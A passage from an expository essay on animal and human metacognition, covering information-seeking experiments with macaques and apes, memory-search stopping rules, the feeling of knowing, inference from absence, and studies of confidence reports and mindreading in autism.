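With the less popular food, the macaques looked on 56 per cent of obvious trials and 92 per cent of ambiguous ones when looking was easy. If ℓ is set to 1 for this condition, the model matches these rates when ρ is 0.79 on obvious trials and 0.087 on ambiguous ones. Making it harder to look should reduce ℓ and leave ρ unchanged. When looking was harder, the macaques looked on 29 per cent of obvious trials, which the model matches if ℓ falls to 0.32. With that value, the model predicts that they will look on 79 per cent of ambiguous trials, and they actually looked on 73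 per cent.

Researchers have used the effect of effort as evidence against simpler explanations. Subias and colleagues found that five macaques tended to look less when looking became harder, but only on obvious trials. They argue that this contradicts associative learning, which they expect to produce an equal change on both kinds of trial. They also cite the argument that if response competition drove apes' looks, extra effort should not affect some trials more than others. But in the model, extra effort reduces looking by 27 percentage points on obvious trials and by only 13 on ambiguous ones. The urges are more evenly matched on obvious trials, so weakening the urge to look changes the result more often. An animal that had learned the value of looking from reward could show a similar pattern, because looking gains it almost nothing on obvious trials and a little extra effort would outweigh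 that gain.

Varying the value of the reward provides a better test. If better food strengthens only the urge to reach, an animal that saw where the food was hidden should look less often when the food is better. In Call's 2010 experiments, apes looked more often for better food, even if they had watched it being hidden. Call compares them to a traveller who checks again for a passport before a trip, because checking is easy and forgetting the passport would have serious consequences. Response competition can explain this result only if better food strengthens the urge to look more than it strengthens the urge to reach. Some evidence supports this, since the macaques with the single tube looked about twice as often when it contained a peanut.

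With four tubes, however, the macaques as a group looked about equally often for both kinds of food. When looking was hard, four tended to look more for a peanut, but the increase was statistically significant in only one monkey, and only on ambiguous trials. Two others looked significantly less for a peanut on ambiguous trials. Subias and colleagues interpret the increases as evidence against response competition. But the model predicts no change if better food speeds up both timers by the same factor, so the group result is not evidence against the model.

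Even if apes do check in the way Call describes, they may not need to represent their own memory. Let V be the value of the food, p the chance of choosing correctly without a look, q the chance with one, and k the effort of looking. Looking pays when

(q − p)V > k.

Better food makes the left side larger. So does a longer delay, because p falls as the memory fades. Call found that apes did look more when they had to wait longer between the hiding and the choice. An ape following this rule needs some signal that varies with p, but a belief about where the food *probably* is would provide one, as in Carruthers' account of the memory test.

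On obvious trials, looking raised the macaques' accuracy from 99 to 100 per cent, so by this rule a look was worthwhile only if its effort mattered less to them than about a hundredth of the food. They may have looked unnecessarily because they were less sure than their accuracy justified, or for some reason other than to check.

### Learned cues, surprise and posture

An animal can also learn that some visible feature of a trial means that looking will be useful. The most likely feature is the barrier that hides the baiting, which could serve as a cue like the row labels in the lookup table for the two-tube game. If so, looking should develop with experience and depend on the barrier, regardless of what the animal knows. Subias and colleagues did not use a barrier, but they acknowledge that the experimenter's hand movements and the time she took also differed between obvious and ambiguous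 trials. Seven of their ten monkeys had already experienced some ambiguous baiting in a preliminary study. Rosati and Santos's study is better evidence here because each monkey made only one decision, so it could not have learned a cue over repeated trials.

Hampton adds a cue that the animal itself produces. Monkeys that don't know the answer often look back and forth between the options and take longer to respond. They could learn that looking or declining brings more reward after such hesitation, much as they could learn this about a barrier.

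Surprise could have a similar effect. Before the test, Subias and colleagues trained their macaques to watch the food go into a tube and find it from memory. A trial that breaks this routine might make a monkey pause and look around just because the trial is unexpected. If so, the looking should fade as such trials become familiar, and other odd events should trigger it even when the monkey knows where the food is.

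A monkey could also use its posture instead of its memory to keep track of the food. If it leans towards the baited tube or stays in front of it, it only has to reach for the nearest tube. A monkey that didn't see the baiting has no such position to keep and may be more likely to move about and look. This explanation predicts that the difference in looking between seen and unseen trials will shrink if the monkey has to move before it chooses, or if its position doesn't help it find the food.

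### Seeing the answer again

Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) tested these explanations together, using a computerised task, in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*. On each trial, a monkey had something to remember and could take the memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The researchers compared the hypothesis that monkeys monitor their memory with six others: general search, response competition, learned routines, cues from the monkey's own behaviour, surprise and posture.

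Moving the task to a computer weakens several of these explanations. The monkey has no hidden food to find by looking around, and it does not have to bend down to get information. If it decides before the test appears, as in Hampton's opt-out test, it has no answer in front of it to compete with the request for help, and it can't yet have hesitated between the answers.

Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of the six rival explanations. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether it had varied naturally or the experimenters had made it worse. The natural variation is particularly informative because, if memory varies between trials that look the same from outside, the monkey can't use a public signal such as a long delay to tell when it needs help. There was also limited evidence that monkeys used how fluently a memory came to them as a cue.

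The study is evidence that monkeys can use memory strength as a cue for seeking information. Basile and colleagues regard this as consistent with introspection. The results are much harder than those of the tubes task to explain by saying that the monkey looks only because no tendency to reach is strong enough.

Whether memory strength is more than a first-order cue depends partly on how it influences the monkey's decision. Hampton describes three ways this could happen. The monkey might have an internal flag that indicates a memory is there without revealing its content. It might retrieve an image of the picture and respond to how vivid the image is. Or it might try to recall the occasion on which it saw the picture, and ask for help if it can't.

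The flag is the most promising candidate for a signal about the monkey's own memory. It carries no information about which picture is correct, so it can't just be part of a thought about the picture. Vividness is easier to explain in first-order terms. A bright light can make an animal respond faster without any thought about brightness, and a vivid image might similarly make the monkey more ready to take the test. Basile and colleagues' main result fits both mechanisms, because in either case the monkey asks to see the answer again when its memory is weak. The flag could also be interpreted in first-order terms, as a signal that taking the test now will probably bring a reward.

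Reward may have taught the monkeys to use this cue, as in the opt-out test, and Hampton's view allows for that. His main point is that a private assessment of memory would mean that animals can perceive some of their own cognitive states. But a state can control behaviour without the animal perceiving it.

Evidence from brain damage suggests that the decision involves more than the memory itself. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* cites several studies of monkeys with impaired function in part of the prefrontal cortex, whose judgements about memory or perception no longer matched their actual memory or perception. The monkeys behaved as if they did not know something they did know. This should not happen if a strong memory acted directly on the decision, so some further process must make the strength of the memory available for choosing. However, that process could consist of attaching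 a learned value to each option, so these studies do not show that healthy monkeys represent their memory as such.

### Choosing what to find out

Other experiments have changed the information that the animal needs. In 2013, Beran, Smith and Perdue tested chimpanzees that had learned to use symbols for words. The chimpanzees had to name a food item to get it. Marsh explains that they sometimes knew beforehand what the item was and sometimes did not, and that they checked more often when they needed to. Since seeing the food was not enough to get it, a general habit of foraging is a poor explanation, but response competition could still explain the result. A chimpanzee that knows the item is a banana has a strong tendency to give that name, while one that doesn't know has no name ready and may look instead.

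Some tasks let the animal choose between several sources of information or decide when it has seen enough. Malassis, Gheusi and Fagot let baboons ask to see either of two stimuli again, and the baboons chose the more useful repeat. A weak urge to answer does not easily explain this choice, because both options were requests for information. Tu, Pani and Hampton had rhesus monkeys uncover a picture by removing blocks before they classified it. When a single block hid all the relevant information, the monkeys continued until they had removed it, so they were not just removing a fixed number of blocks. But they could have succeeded by gathering evidence until it clearly favoured one answer, without also representing how much they knew.

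In Kornell, Son and Terrace's 2007 hint experiment, monkeys had to learn by trial and error to touch a set of pictures in the right order. They could ask for a hint that marked the next picture, but completing a trial with hints earned them a poorer reward. They asked for fewer hints as they learned the order. A monkey that monitors its knowledge would do this, but so would one that chose whichever action had the highest learned value. The value of touching the right picture rises with practice, until the hint's benefit no longer makes up for the poorer reward. Response competition could also account for some of the change, because the hint was available at the same time as the pictures.

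Infants can ask another person. In 2016, Goupil and colleagues had 20-month-olds remember where a toy was and point to the place. Some could turn to a parent for help, while a control group had to decide alone. Infants who could ask did so selectively, on difficult choices and when they would otherwise have been likely to make a mistake, and they performed better as a result. Goupil and colleagues conclude that infants monitor their uncertainty and communicate it. Like adaptive opting out, selective asking shows that the behavior depends on the state of the infant's memory. But an infant with no clear place to point might also look to a parent out of unease, without meaning to say that it has forgotten.

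Toddlers also ask for information or help outside such experiments. *Growing Communicators* (2026) reports that they did so in just over 8 per cent of interactions, or about five times an hour. Asking is therefore a regular part of how toddlers communicate, but these counts don't show whether they ask mainly when they lack the answer.

### Differences between species

Old World monkeys such as macaques and baboons have mostly passed information-seeking tests. Capuchins have produced contradictory results, and have sometimes searched for food when they had no need to. Lemurs have shown little evidence of success. Marsh cites a study in which dogs preferred a person who indicated where food was to one who gave no information. In her view, an experiment testing whether rats prefer informative stimuli gave equivocal results.

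Call has argued from the mixture of successes and failures against simple explanations, much as the pigeons' weak results in opt-out tests count against the simplest reward account. If response competition were enough, capuchins should succeed too, since they must also choose between looking and reaching. But the timer model shows how an animal might fail even though its memory affects its choice. If the urge to look is ten times as strong as in the macaques' easy condition and the urge to reach is unchanged, the animal will look on 93 per cent of obvious trials and 99 per cent of ambiguous ones. A short experiment could easily miss that difference.

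One of the Japanese macaques, Yubisashi, behaved much like this. He looked on 89 per cent of obvious trials and 94 per cent of ambiguous ones, which was not a significant difference. But whenever he didn't look on an obvious trial, he chose correctly, so he had remembered where the food was. So an animal that doesn't look selectively may still be able to tell when it remembers, and may just look whenever it can.

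## Searching memory and deciding when to stop

Someone who can't think of a name has to decide whether to keep trying, often without knowing whether the name is in memory. Searching memory, like looking into a tube, takes effort and may not be worth it. But looking shows what is in the tube, whereas a memory search that has found nothing so far might succeed a second later, so the searcher needs some rule for when to stop.

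In a constructed example, the answer to a question is in memory with probability q. If it is there, it comes to mind at a rate of 0.5 per second, so the chance that it arrives in the next tenth of a second is about 5 per cent, however long the search has lasted. If it isn't there, it never comes. Recalling it is worth 1, and each second of searching costs 0.05. After t seconds without success, the probability that the answer is there has fallen to

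p(t) = q e^(−0.5t) / (q e^(−0.5t) + 1 − q).

Further searching gains 0.5p(t) per second on average and loses 0.05, so it is worthwhile as long as p(t) is above 0.1. Because p(t) only falls while nothing is retrieved, searching won't become worthwhile again later, and the searcher should give up when p(t) reaches 0.1. This takes about 4.4 seconds if q is 0.5 and 8.8 seconds if q is 0.9.

If q is 0.5 for every question, a searcher with a timer set to 4.4 seconds does as well as one that calculates p(t). Some models of list recall use a fixed rule like this. *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) describes one that stops after a set time and another that stops after a set number of failed attempts.

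A timer does worse when questions differ. Suppose q is 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest. A searcher that can't tell them apart still does best with 4.4 seconds, for a net gain of 0.29 per question. One that can tell them apart searches for up to 8.8 seconds on the promising questions and skips the others, which raises the net gain to 0.38. It needs a signal that differs between the two kinds of question, but it doesn't need to estimate q, because a strong signal could simply set a longer timer.

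### Sources of the feeling of knowing

The feeling of knowing could be such a signal. In Hart's 1965 experiments, people who failed to answer a question judged whether the answer was in their memory and then tried to pick it out from several alternatives. Many later studies have confirmed that these judgements predict success better than chance, though far from perfectly, according to Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*

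Hart proposed that an internal monitor directly detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat compares it to a computer's directory, which lists file names so one can check whether a file exists without opening it. If the monitor finds nothing, the person answers "don't know" and, as Koriat (1995) points out, saves the effort of searching for something that isn't there. A perfect directory would make q either 0 or 1 for every question, so nobody would need to give up on a search once it had begun. People do give up, so any such monitor must be imperfect, or people must not rely on it alone.

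In his accessibility account, Koriat argues that there is no such monitor, and that people find out whether they know something by trying to retrieve it. Even when the attempt fails, it brings up clues, such as part of a word or something associated with it. The more clues come to mind, and the more easily and vividly they come, the stronger the feeling of knowing. On this view, the feeling is accurate only to the extent that clues tend to come from memories the person can eventually retrieve, and misleading clues can produce it too. For example, someone trying to name the small principality between France and Spain might think of Liechtenstein. A separate monitor could still detect that "Andorra" was in memory, but on Koriat's account, the feeling of knowing would be based on the clues that the mistaken retrieval brought up.

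The other main account traces the feeling of knowing to the familiarity of the question. Callaway and colleagues describe several findings that support it. People feel more confident that they know the answer to an arithmetic problem if it looks like one they have seen before. Recent exposure to words in a question strengthens the feeling without improving recall, while exposure to the answer does not strengthen it. People also take less time to estimate whether they will be able to recall an answer than to recall it, so the estimate can't depend on the outcome of a full search.

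Familiarity can also explain some very fast "don't know" answers. *Knowing that you don't know* reports six experiments on questions people couldn't answer, several of them about stories they had read. In some conditions, readers answered "don't know" faster when the story gave no information about the answer than when it explicitly said the answer was unknown. If readers had to find a record of their ignorance, the explicit statement should have made them faster. But that statement also makes the question familiar, which might prompt a search, whereas an unfamiliar question can be dismissed at once. Consistent with this, answer speed was related to how familiar the question was.

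The two accounts are compatible, and Callaway and colleagues think people probably use several sources of information, perhaps familiarity at first and the progress of retrieval later. An entry in Hart's directory would describe what memory contains. But familiarity is a reaction to the question, and a clue such as "it starts with A" is about the name. Either could make a person search longer even if they had no representation of the state of their memory.

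### Giving up on weak memories

People who report a strong feeling of knowing also search longer before giving up. But they usually report the feeling after the search, so they may be inferring from its length that they nearly knew the answer. Callaway and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring memory beforehand, and compared people's behaviour with that of a model that stops searching at the best possible moment.

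The model treats recall as gradual progress towards a threshold. At each step, progress z changes by a random amount x:

z(t) = z(t − 1) + x(t), where x(t) has mean v and variance σ².

The mean v is the strength of the memory, and the item comes to mind when z reaches the threshold. The process that decides whether to continue has access to z and the time spent, t, but v must be estimated from them. Without firm initial expectations about v, the estimate is close to z/t, the average rate of progress so far. Callaway and colleagues treat this changing estimate as the feeling of knowing. The search continues as long as the expected benefit of going on, including the option to stop at any later step, outweighs the time and effort involved.

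The model predicts that people will recall strong memories faster than weak ones, which would happen even if they had no control over the search. It also predicts that they will take longer to give up on stronger memories, because the search for a very weak memory makes so little progress that it soon looks hopeless, while the search for a borderline one leaves them in doubt.

In the first experiment, people studied 40 image-word pairs for two seconds each. They then saw each image twice in a pretest and tried to type its word. On the main trials, a correct word earned three cents, a wrong one lost a cent, and skipping cost nothing. Every second left on a 15-second timer earned another tenth of a cent whatever the response, so people could earn more by quickly skipping words they were unlikely to recall.

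The analysis covered 506 people. Excluding errors and timeouts, they recalled 94 per cent of the words they had recalled both times in the pretest, but less than 2 per cent of those they had never recalled. They took an estimated 0.4 seconds longer to skip a word they had recalled both times than one they had never recalled. When they did recall a word, they were about a second faster if they had recalled it both times in the pretest. A version of the model in which search stopped at random times could not reproduce the difference in skipping times under any settings.

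The second experiment, with 501 people in the analysis, showed that people also exert control during the search. Two images were available on each trial, but people could see only one at a time and had to press a key to switch. They could earn the reward by recalling the word for either. Before settling on an image, they tended to stay about 0.1 seconds longer with one whose word they had remembered well in the pretest. They also left an image about 0.4 seconds sooner if they had remembered the *other* image's word well. As the optimal model predicts, they rarely spent a long time on the weaker of the two memories.

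These results are good evidence that people direct their searches according to how likely each search is to succeed, but weaker evidence about how they do it. People might produce much the same pattern by following an urge to stay with whichever image is bringing something to mind and to return to one that had seemed promising.

The optimal model has a probability distribution over the strength of the memory being sought and uses it to predict how the search will go, so it contains a very small self-model. But people could behave the same way without one. For a single item, the optimal policy amounts to a boundary on a graph of progress against time, and the searcher gives up whenever progress falls below it. Callaway and colleagues calculated the boundary from a model of the search, but they note that simple model-free learning could approximate it. A Q-learner could store one value for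 continuing and another for stopping at each combination of time and progress. It would have to register its progress but would not have to estimate the strength of the memory.

Their experiments also leave open what people monitor. To keep the mathematics manageable, Callaway and colleagues assumed that the model has perfect access to its own progress. Participants might instead have relied on how familiar an image looked, or remembered failing with it in the pretest. To test for the effect of remembered failures, Callaway and colleagues repeated the skipping analysis without the pretest attempts that had produced no plausible answer. The difference shrank from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds but remained clear.

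### "I would have remembered it"

A person who gives up on a memory search may conclude only that they don't know, or sometimes that there was nothing to remember. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man if he had ever shaken Richard Nixon's hand. The man was sure he hadn't, because it was "not something that one would forget".

How much a failure to remember proves depends on how likely one would be to remember. Suppose that an event had an even chance of happening, that one would remember it with probability h if it had, and that one never has false memories. If one doesn't remember it, the probability that it happened falls from 0.5 to

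(1 − h)/(2 − h).

If h is 0.95, as it might be for a handshake with a president, this probability is about 5 per cent. For a handshake with a minor diplomat, h might be only 0.2, and the probability is still 44 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the memory search in the earlier example. After 4.4 seconds, an answer that was in memory would have come to mind with probability 8/9, so failing to recall it by then lowers the probability that it is there from 0.5 to 0.1.

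This dependence on h is the basis of the strongest argument that memory search requires a self-model. The man finds no memory whether the question is about a president or a diplomat. To draw different conclusions in the two cases, he seems to need a belief about his own memory, namely that he would have remembered the president. Mazor (2025), in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, makes this argument about absence in general. He describes a shopper who smells no durian, a fruit with an intense odour, and suspects that the shop has none. She then sniffs a mandarin to check her nose and becomes more certain, although smelling the mandarin gives her evidence only that her sense of smell is working, not about the shop's stock of durians.

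Experiments show that people reason about what someone would remember. Gentner and Collins had 14 students rate the likelihood of various events from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, the students judged whether a niece who had seen an oriole and a starling had ever seen a robin. The average rating across the scenarios was 1.26, but it fell to −0.78 when the students learned that the person did not remember the event. The drop was much larger for memorable events (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for less memorable ones (from 0.12 to −0.59). Not remembering the event also lowered the ratings more if the person was an expert on the subject.

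The students were judging other people's memories, so their ratings show a general understanding of memory that they may not apply to themselves. In a 1977 study by Brown, Lewis and Monk, which Mazor discusses, people judged their own memories. After studying a list of names, they were especially confident both in recognising their own name when it had been on the list and in ruling it out when it had not. Good memory for one's own name explains only the first result. To be more confident that their name was missing, people also had to treat failing to recognise it as stronger evidence of absence than failing to recognise another name.

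Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to believe the opposite. In a later memory test, the first group was more likely to classify common words as new, and the second group showed the reverse pattern. This finding supports Mazor's argument better than the others do, because changing people's beliefs about memory changed their answers.

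A belief that common words are easy to remember is a meta-representation, because it is about memory, but it is a single fact and falls short of a self-model. Mazor distinguishes internal models from lists of facts because a model can generate predictions about situations its owner has never encountered.

*Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, by Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, gives better evidence that adults have more than model-free metacognition. They showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they had not seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players, and their decision times reflected uncertainty in a similar way. Other people could not detect the pretence. Some pretenders may have drawn on memories of earlier games instead of simulating their own ignorance. Even if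 people can simulate themselves when asked, they may not do so when they can't recall a name.

### Learning what a failed search means

The main reply to Mazor's argument is that people who often fail to remember things, and later find out whether those things happened, could learn when a failed search means "no". Such a learner might store a high value for answering "no" when a question concerns a famous person and nothing has come to mind after two seconds. The stored value would depend on h, because h affects how often "no" turns out to be right. But the learner wouldn't need to represent h, just as the agent in the two-tube game didn't need to represent its ignorance.

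Proust, in *How does metacognition work?*, gives a similar account of the feeling of knowing. She argues that the brain predicts whether a search will succeed from features of its own activity, such as how quickly that activity starts and how coherent it is. The brain then uses the outcomes to recalibrate its thresholds for later predictions. This process produces a feeling that guides action, and neither the prediction nor the feeling requires a meta-representation.

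Mazor accepts that such learning occurs. In visual search, where people look for a target among other items, missing a target makes them slower to report the next absence but doesn't affect how fast they report a target that is there. They could be adjusting a threshold after each error without representing their own perception. But Mazor objects that they also need a starting value for the threshold. He and Fleming (2022) had people look for a red dot among blue dots, where it would stand out, or among blue dots and red squares, where it would not. The first four trials had no target. On the first trial, people in the easy condition quickly reported that the dot was absent, however many items there were, while people in the hard condition took longer as the number of items grew.

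The participants cannot have learned this during the experiment. But adults have spent their lives looking for coloured things, and the values they learned could generalise to a new display with similar features. Mazor discusses another case that fits this explanation well. An inverted N stands out immediately among normal Ns, yet people who are looking for one search the whole display before deciding that it is absent. He interprets this as a gap in their self-model, but it could also be because they have had little practice at looking for inverted letters.

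A harder case for learned links is one where the usual outcome is misleading. O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming (2025) give an example in *Metacognition as modal cognition*. The signal is noisy in the same way as the dense and sparse patterns earlier, but it averages +1 when a stimulus is present and −1 when it is absent. An observer who reports a stimulus whenever the signal is above zero again detects 84 per cent of stimuli. On one trial the signal is −2.5, and she reports no stimulus. Would she have noticed one on that trial? Most likely, there was no stimulus and the noise was −1.5. With the same noise, a stimulus would have produced a signal of −0.5, so she would have missed it.

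Experience could teach the observer the 84 per cent figure, but to realise that she would have missed a stimulus on this particular trial, she has to work out how noisy her perception was and imagine the same moment with the stimulus present. A comparable case for memory would be someone who normally remembers everyone she meets but knows she had a fever during one conference. She may be less willing than usual to conclude that she didn't meet someone there. If she has never had feedback on memories formed during a fever, a learned link between types of question and answers can't easily explain her caution.

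Some evidence from perception supports this. When a target is faint, people often can't tell whether they missed it or there was nothing to see. But when they miss a target because their attention is occupied, they are less confident in answering "no" than when the target really was absent. Mazor suggests that people can tell how attentive they were and take it into account. However, attention varies constantly in everyday life, so people have had many chances to learn that "no" is less reliable when they are distracted.

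### Foraging in memory

Todd and Hills (2020) propose in *Foraging in Mind* that searching memory resembles searching for food. Both require something like a map and a way to move around it, and in both the searcher must balance exploiting what it has found against exploring elsewhere. Many foragers search close to where they have just found food and move further away when they stop finding any, which biologists call area-restricted search. Similarly, a person listing as many animals as possible might name several pets, then switch to farm animals as pets become harder to think of.

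The stopping rules are alike too. According to Charnov's (1976) classic model of foraging, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of return there falls to the average rate across the environment. A bird that usually finds ten berries a minute should leave a bush when it yields fewer than that. The searcher in the constructed example stops when its expected gain falls to 0.05 per second, which is the same rule if that rate is taken as what its time would be worth elsewhere.

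Todd and Hills draw implications for deliberation and self-awareness, and for which other species might share these abilities. But if memory search evolved from foraging, it may also have inherited a stopping rule that requires little self-knowledge. Mazor points out that a forager can follow Charnov's rule by tracking a single number, its overall rate of return, without a model of the world or of itself. A person listing animals could likewise move on from pets because names were coming too slowly. The "map" need not be about memory either, since a representation that places cats close to dogs is about animals. A failed search might then end simply because the person moves on to something else, although Carruthers and Williams think it can also produce a representation with the content "unknown".

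There is little direct evidence that other animals search their memories in this way. The opt-out and information-seeking experiments show that monkeys' choices depend on whether a memory is available, but they don't measure how long a monkey tries to retrieve a memory before giving up. A monkey that hesitates before declining a test might be undecided between responses rather than searching its memory. A closer parallel to Callaway and colleagues' first experiment would measure beforehand how well a monkey remembered each item, then let it abandon a trial at any moment. If the monkey took longer to give up on items it remembered better, that would suggest that how long it searched depended on how the search was progressing. The experiment would also have to prevent the monkey from learning a separate waiting time for each item.

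## Whether human confidence judgements and animal tests share a mechanism

People can take the same opt-out tests as monkeys and also report how confident they are, so psychologists can check whether the two abilities depend on the same process. If people decline a hard trial by consulting the self-model they use to report confidence, those who are good at one task should be good at the other. Adding a task that also uses the self-model should disrupt both, and a condition that impairs one should impair the other.

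Carruthers and Williams think that human confidence reports and animal opt-out tests rely on different mechanisms. In their view, people report confidence by turning mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel, on themselves, whereas opting out only requires weighing risks. They point out that mindreading develops in infancy, while people learn to judge their own knowledge later and never become very accurate. They also argue that if our monkey-like ancestors could already monitor their knowledge, evolution should have greatly improved this ability in humans, who depend so much on learning. This argument is only suggestive, because an ability can remain crude if a crude version is good enough.

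Other philosophers disagree about how self-knowledge relates to mindreading. Alvin Goldman holds that people know their own minds first and understand others by imagining being in their position. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose separate systems for self-knowledge and mindreading. All three predicted that autistic people, who often find mindreading difficult, would have no trouble judging their own mental states, whereas Carruthers' view predicts that they would have trouble with both.

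### Opting out and reporting confidence in autism

Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, tested 21 autistic and 22 neurotypical adults of similar age and IQ. In the opt-out task, participants had three seconds to click on the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. They won 10p if they were right and lost 10p if they were wrong, but could skip the trial at no cost by clicking on a red arrow. In the explicit task, they had to choose every time and then answer the question "Are you confident?" If they said yes, they won or lost 10p depending on whether their choice was right. If they said no, they neither won nor lost money.

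Each task had 60 trials. Everyone did the opt-out task first, so that the question about confidence would not suggest a strategy for it. The researchers scored opting out by how much harder the skipped trials were than the ones a person took. They scored confidence reports with a measure called gamma:

G = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

Here a and b are the numbers of confident answers that were right and wrong, and c and d are the same counts for unconfident answers. If someone is confident about 36 of 42 correct choices and 12 of 18 wrong ones, gamma is (36 × 6 − 12 × 6)/(36 × 6 + 12 × 6), or 0.5. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, gamma would be about zero.

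The autistic and neurotypical groups were about equally good at comparing the lines and dots. In both groups, the trials people skipped were harder than the ones they took, and the effect was similar in size (d = 0.67 in the autistic group and 0.76 in the neurotypical group, where d is the size of an effect in standard deviations). The groups did not differ significantly in how selectively they opted out (d = 0.31). But the autistic participants' confidence reports matched their accuracy less well (d = 0.67), and they also did worse on two tests of mindreading. Across all 43 participants, the correlation between opting out selectively and reporting confidence accurately was not significant (0.12).

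Mindreading scores accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in gamma, but less than 1 per cent in opting out. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that explicit confidence judgements use the same resources as mindreading, while opting out does not require people to represent their own uncertainty. People say they opted out because they were uncertain, but Nicholson and colleagues reply that anyone good at explaining behaviour could work this out afterwards.

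Grainger, Williams and Lind (2016), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control processes in children with autism spectrum disorder*, also found less accurate confidence judgements in autistic children. *Metacognitive monitoring and the hypercorrection effect in autism and the general population* found the same, but with only 11 autistic children and 11 others. However, autistic adults and adolescents have judged how well they had learned something as accurately as other people. These judgements are also reports about one's own mind, so autism does not seem to impair all such reports equally.

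### Keeping the mindreading system busy

Because autism might affect mindreading and self-knowledge separately, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, also tried to interfere with mindreading in neurotypical adults. They replaced the opt-out task with a gambling task like the one Kornell, Son and Terrace gave to monkeys. After comparing two coloured or pixelated patches, participants chose a triangle to stake 30 points or a circle to stake 10. They won the points if their comparison was right and lost them if it was wrong. The explicit task had the same payoffs, but participants answered "yes" or "no" to the question about confidence instead of choosing a shape.

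The first experiment compared 25 autistic and 25 neurotypical children and adolescents, who did both tasks. The second had 160 adults, mostly students, in four groups of 40. Each group did just one of the tasks, either without distraction or while listening to short phrases and saying which of two words described the speaker's state of mind. In a third experiment, two new groups of 31 did the explicit task while judging whether the speaker was male or female. One group heard ordinary sentences, and the other heard sentences with the words in reverse order, which made it much harder to guess what the speaker was thinking.

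The researchers measured how well bets or reports matched accuracy, relative to how well each person could tell the patches apart. A score of 1 means someone's confidence reflects about as much information as their choices do. The table gives the average scores.

| Participants | Gambling | "Are you confident?" |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical children and adolescents | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Autistic children and adolescents | 1.04 | 0.51 |
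| Adults, no second task | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Adults judging a speaker's state of mind | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Adults judging a speaker's sex, ordinary sentences | not tested | 1.02 |
| Adults judging a speaker's sex, reversed sentences | not tested | 1.73 |

The autistic participants again did significantly worse only in the explicit task (d = 0.67). Judging a speaker's state of mind also made adults' confidence reports significantly less accurate (d = 0.47) but did not significantly affect their bets. Neither version of the task about the speaker's sex had a significant effect.

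The fall from 1.52 to 0.02 exaggerates the effect. The score is divided by people's ability to tell the patches apart, so it can become extreme when someone can barely do so, and its standard deviation in the group with the second task was almost 4. Without that division, the average fell from 1.76 to 1.13, with a standard deviation of about 1 or less in both groups, which is a smaller but more convincing effect.

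The evidence that the second task left gambling unaffected is weaker. Nicholson and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect. It was 0.39 for gambling, which favours no effect but misses their cutoff of 0.33 for firm evidence. They also acknowledge that choosing between changing emotion words may simply be harder than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female", so the explicit task may have suffered from a heavier load on attention or working memory rather than from competition for mindreading.

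Even if the interference is specific to mindreading, confidence reports and bets might still depend on the same internal signal of how strong the evidence is. A report might also require mindreading to turn that signal into an answer about oneself, while a bet might not. Autism or a competing task could then impair the reports and spare the bets. These results therefore count against the idea that betting uses the whole process behind a verbal report, but not against a shared confidence signal.

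### How much a correlation near zero rules out

The lack of correlation between the two tasks may be stronger evidence against a shared signal. Carruthers and Williams argue that if the process that guides opting out also informs confidence reports, people who do well on one task should tend to do well on the other, even if the process represents uncertainty only crudely. They describe the correlation in the 2019 study as nearly zero in both groups.

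With 43 people, however, a correlation of 0.12 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.41. A study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is at least about 0.42. The first experiment of 2021 found a correlation of −0.001 among 50 people, with an interval from about −0.28 to 0.28. Combining the two results, although the tasks and ages differed, gives an estimate of about 0.05, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.26.

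Noisy scores also make correlations smaller. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. If two scores have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the expected correlation between them is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

Nicholson and colleagues do not report the reliability of their measures of opting out, gambling or confidence. If the two scores being correlated each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. The 2019 results would then be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.8, and the combined data with one of about 0.5.

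The opt-out score was probably quite noisy because it depended on the average difficulty of the few trials each person skipped. The autistic group skipped about 6 per cent of trials, or roughly four each, and the neurotypical group skipped about 13 per cent, or roughly eight each. Anyone who never skipped a trial scored zero, as if they could not tell easy trials from hard ones.

The payoffs make this scoring rule especially questionable. Under the decision rule for opt-out tests, if a correct answer gains as much as an error loses, a participant should skip only when her chance of being right is below one half. A guess between two lines is right half the time, so skipping never increased expected winnings. A participant who knew exactly how sure she was and wanted to win as much as possible would have taken every trial, and her score under this rule would have been zero.

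The gambling task has the same problem. If p is the chance of being right, the triangle is worth 30(2p − 1) points on average and the circle 10(2p − 1), so the triangle is better whenever p is above one half. People who chose the circle when unsure may have disliked the larger possible loss. In the explicit task, saying "no" did not increase expected winnings either, but people were at least answering a direct question about their confidence. Differences in risk attitudes could therefore have hidden a relationship between the tasks, even if everyone used the same signal in both.

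A true correlation of exactly zero would also be surprising on Carruthers' own account. The 2021 paper proposes that an easy comparison feels fluent, which puts people in a better mood and makes the risky symbol more attractive. It also notes that people often use fluency as a cue when they report confidence. Gambling and reporting would then share a cue, even if only reporting involved representing one's own mind. If people differ in how reliably fluency follows accuracy, their scores on the two tasks should be at least slightly correlated.

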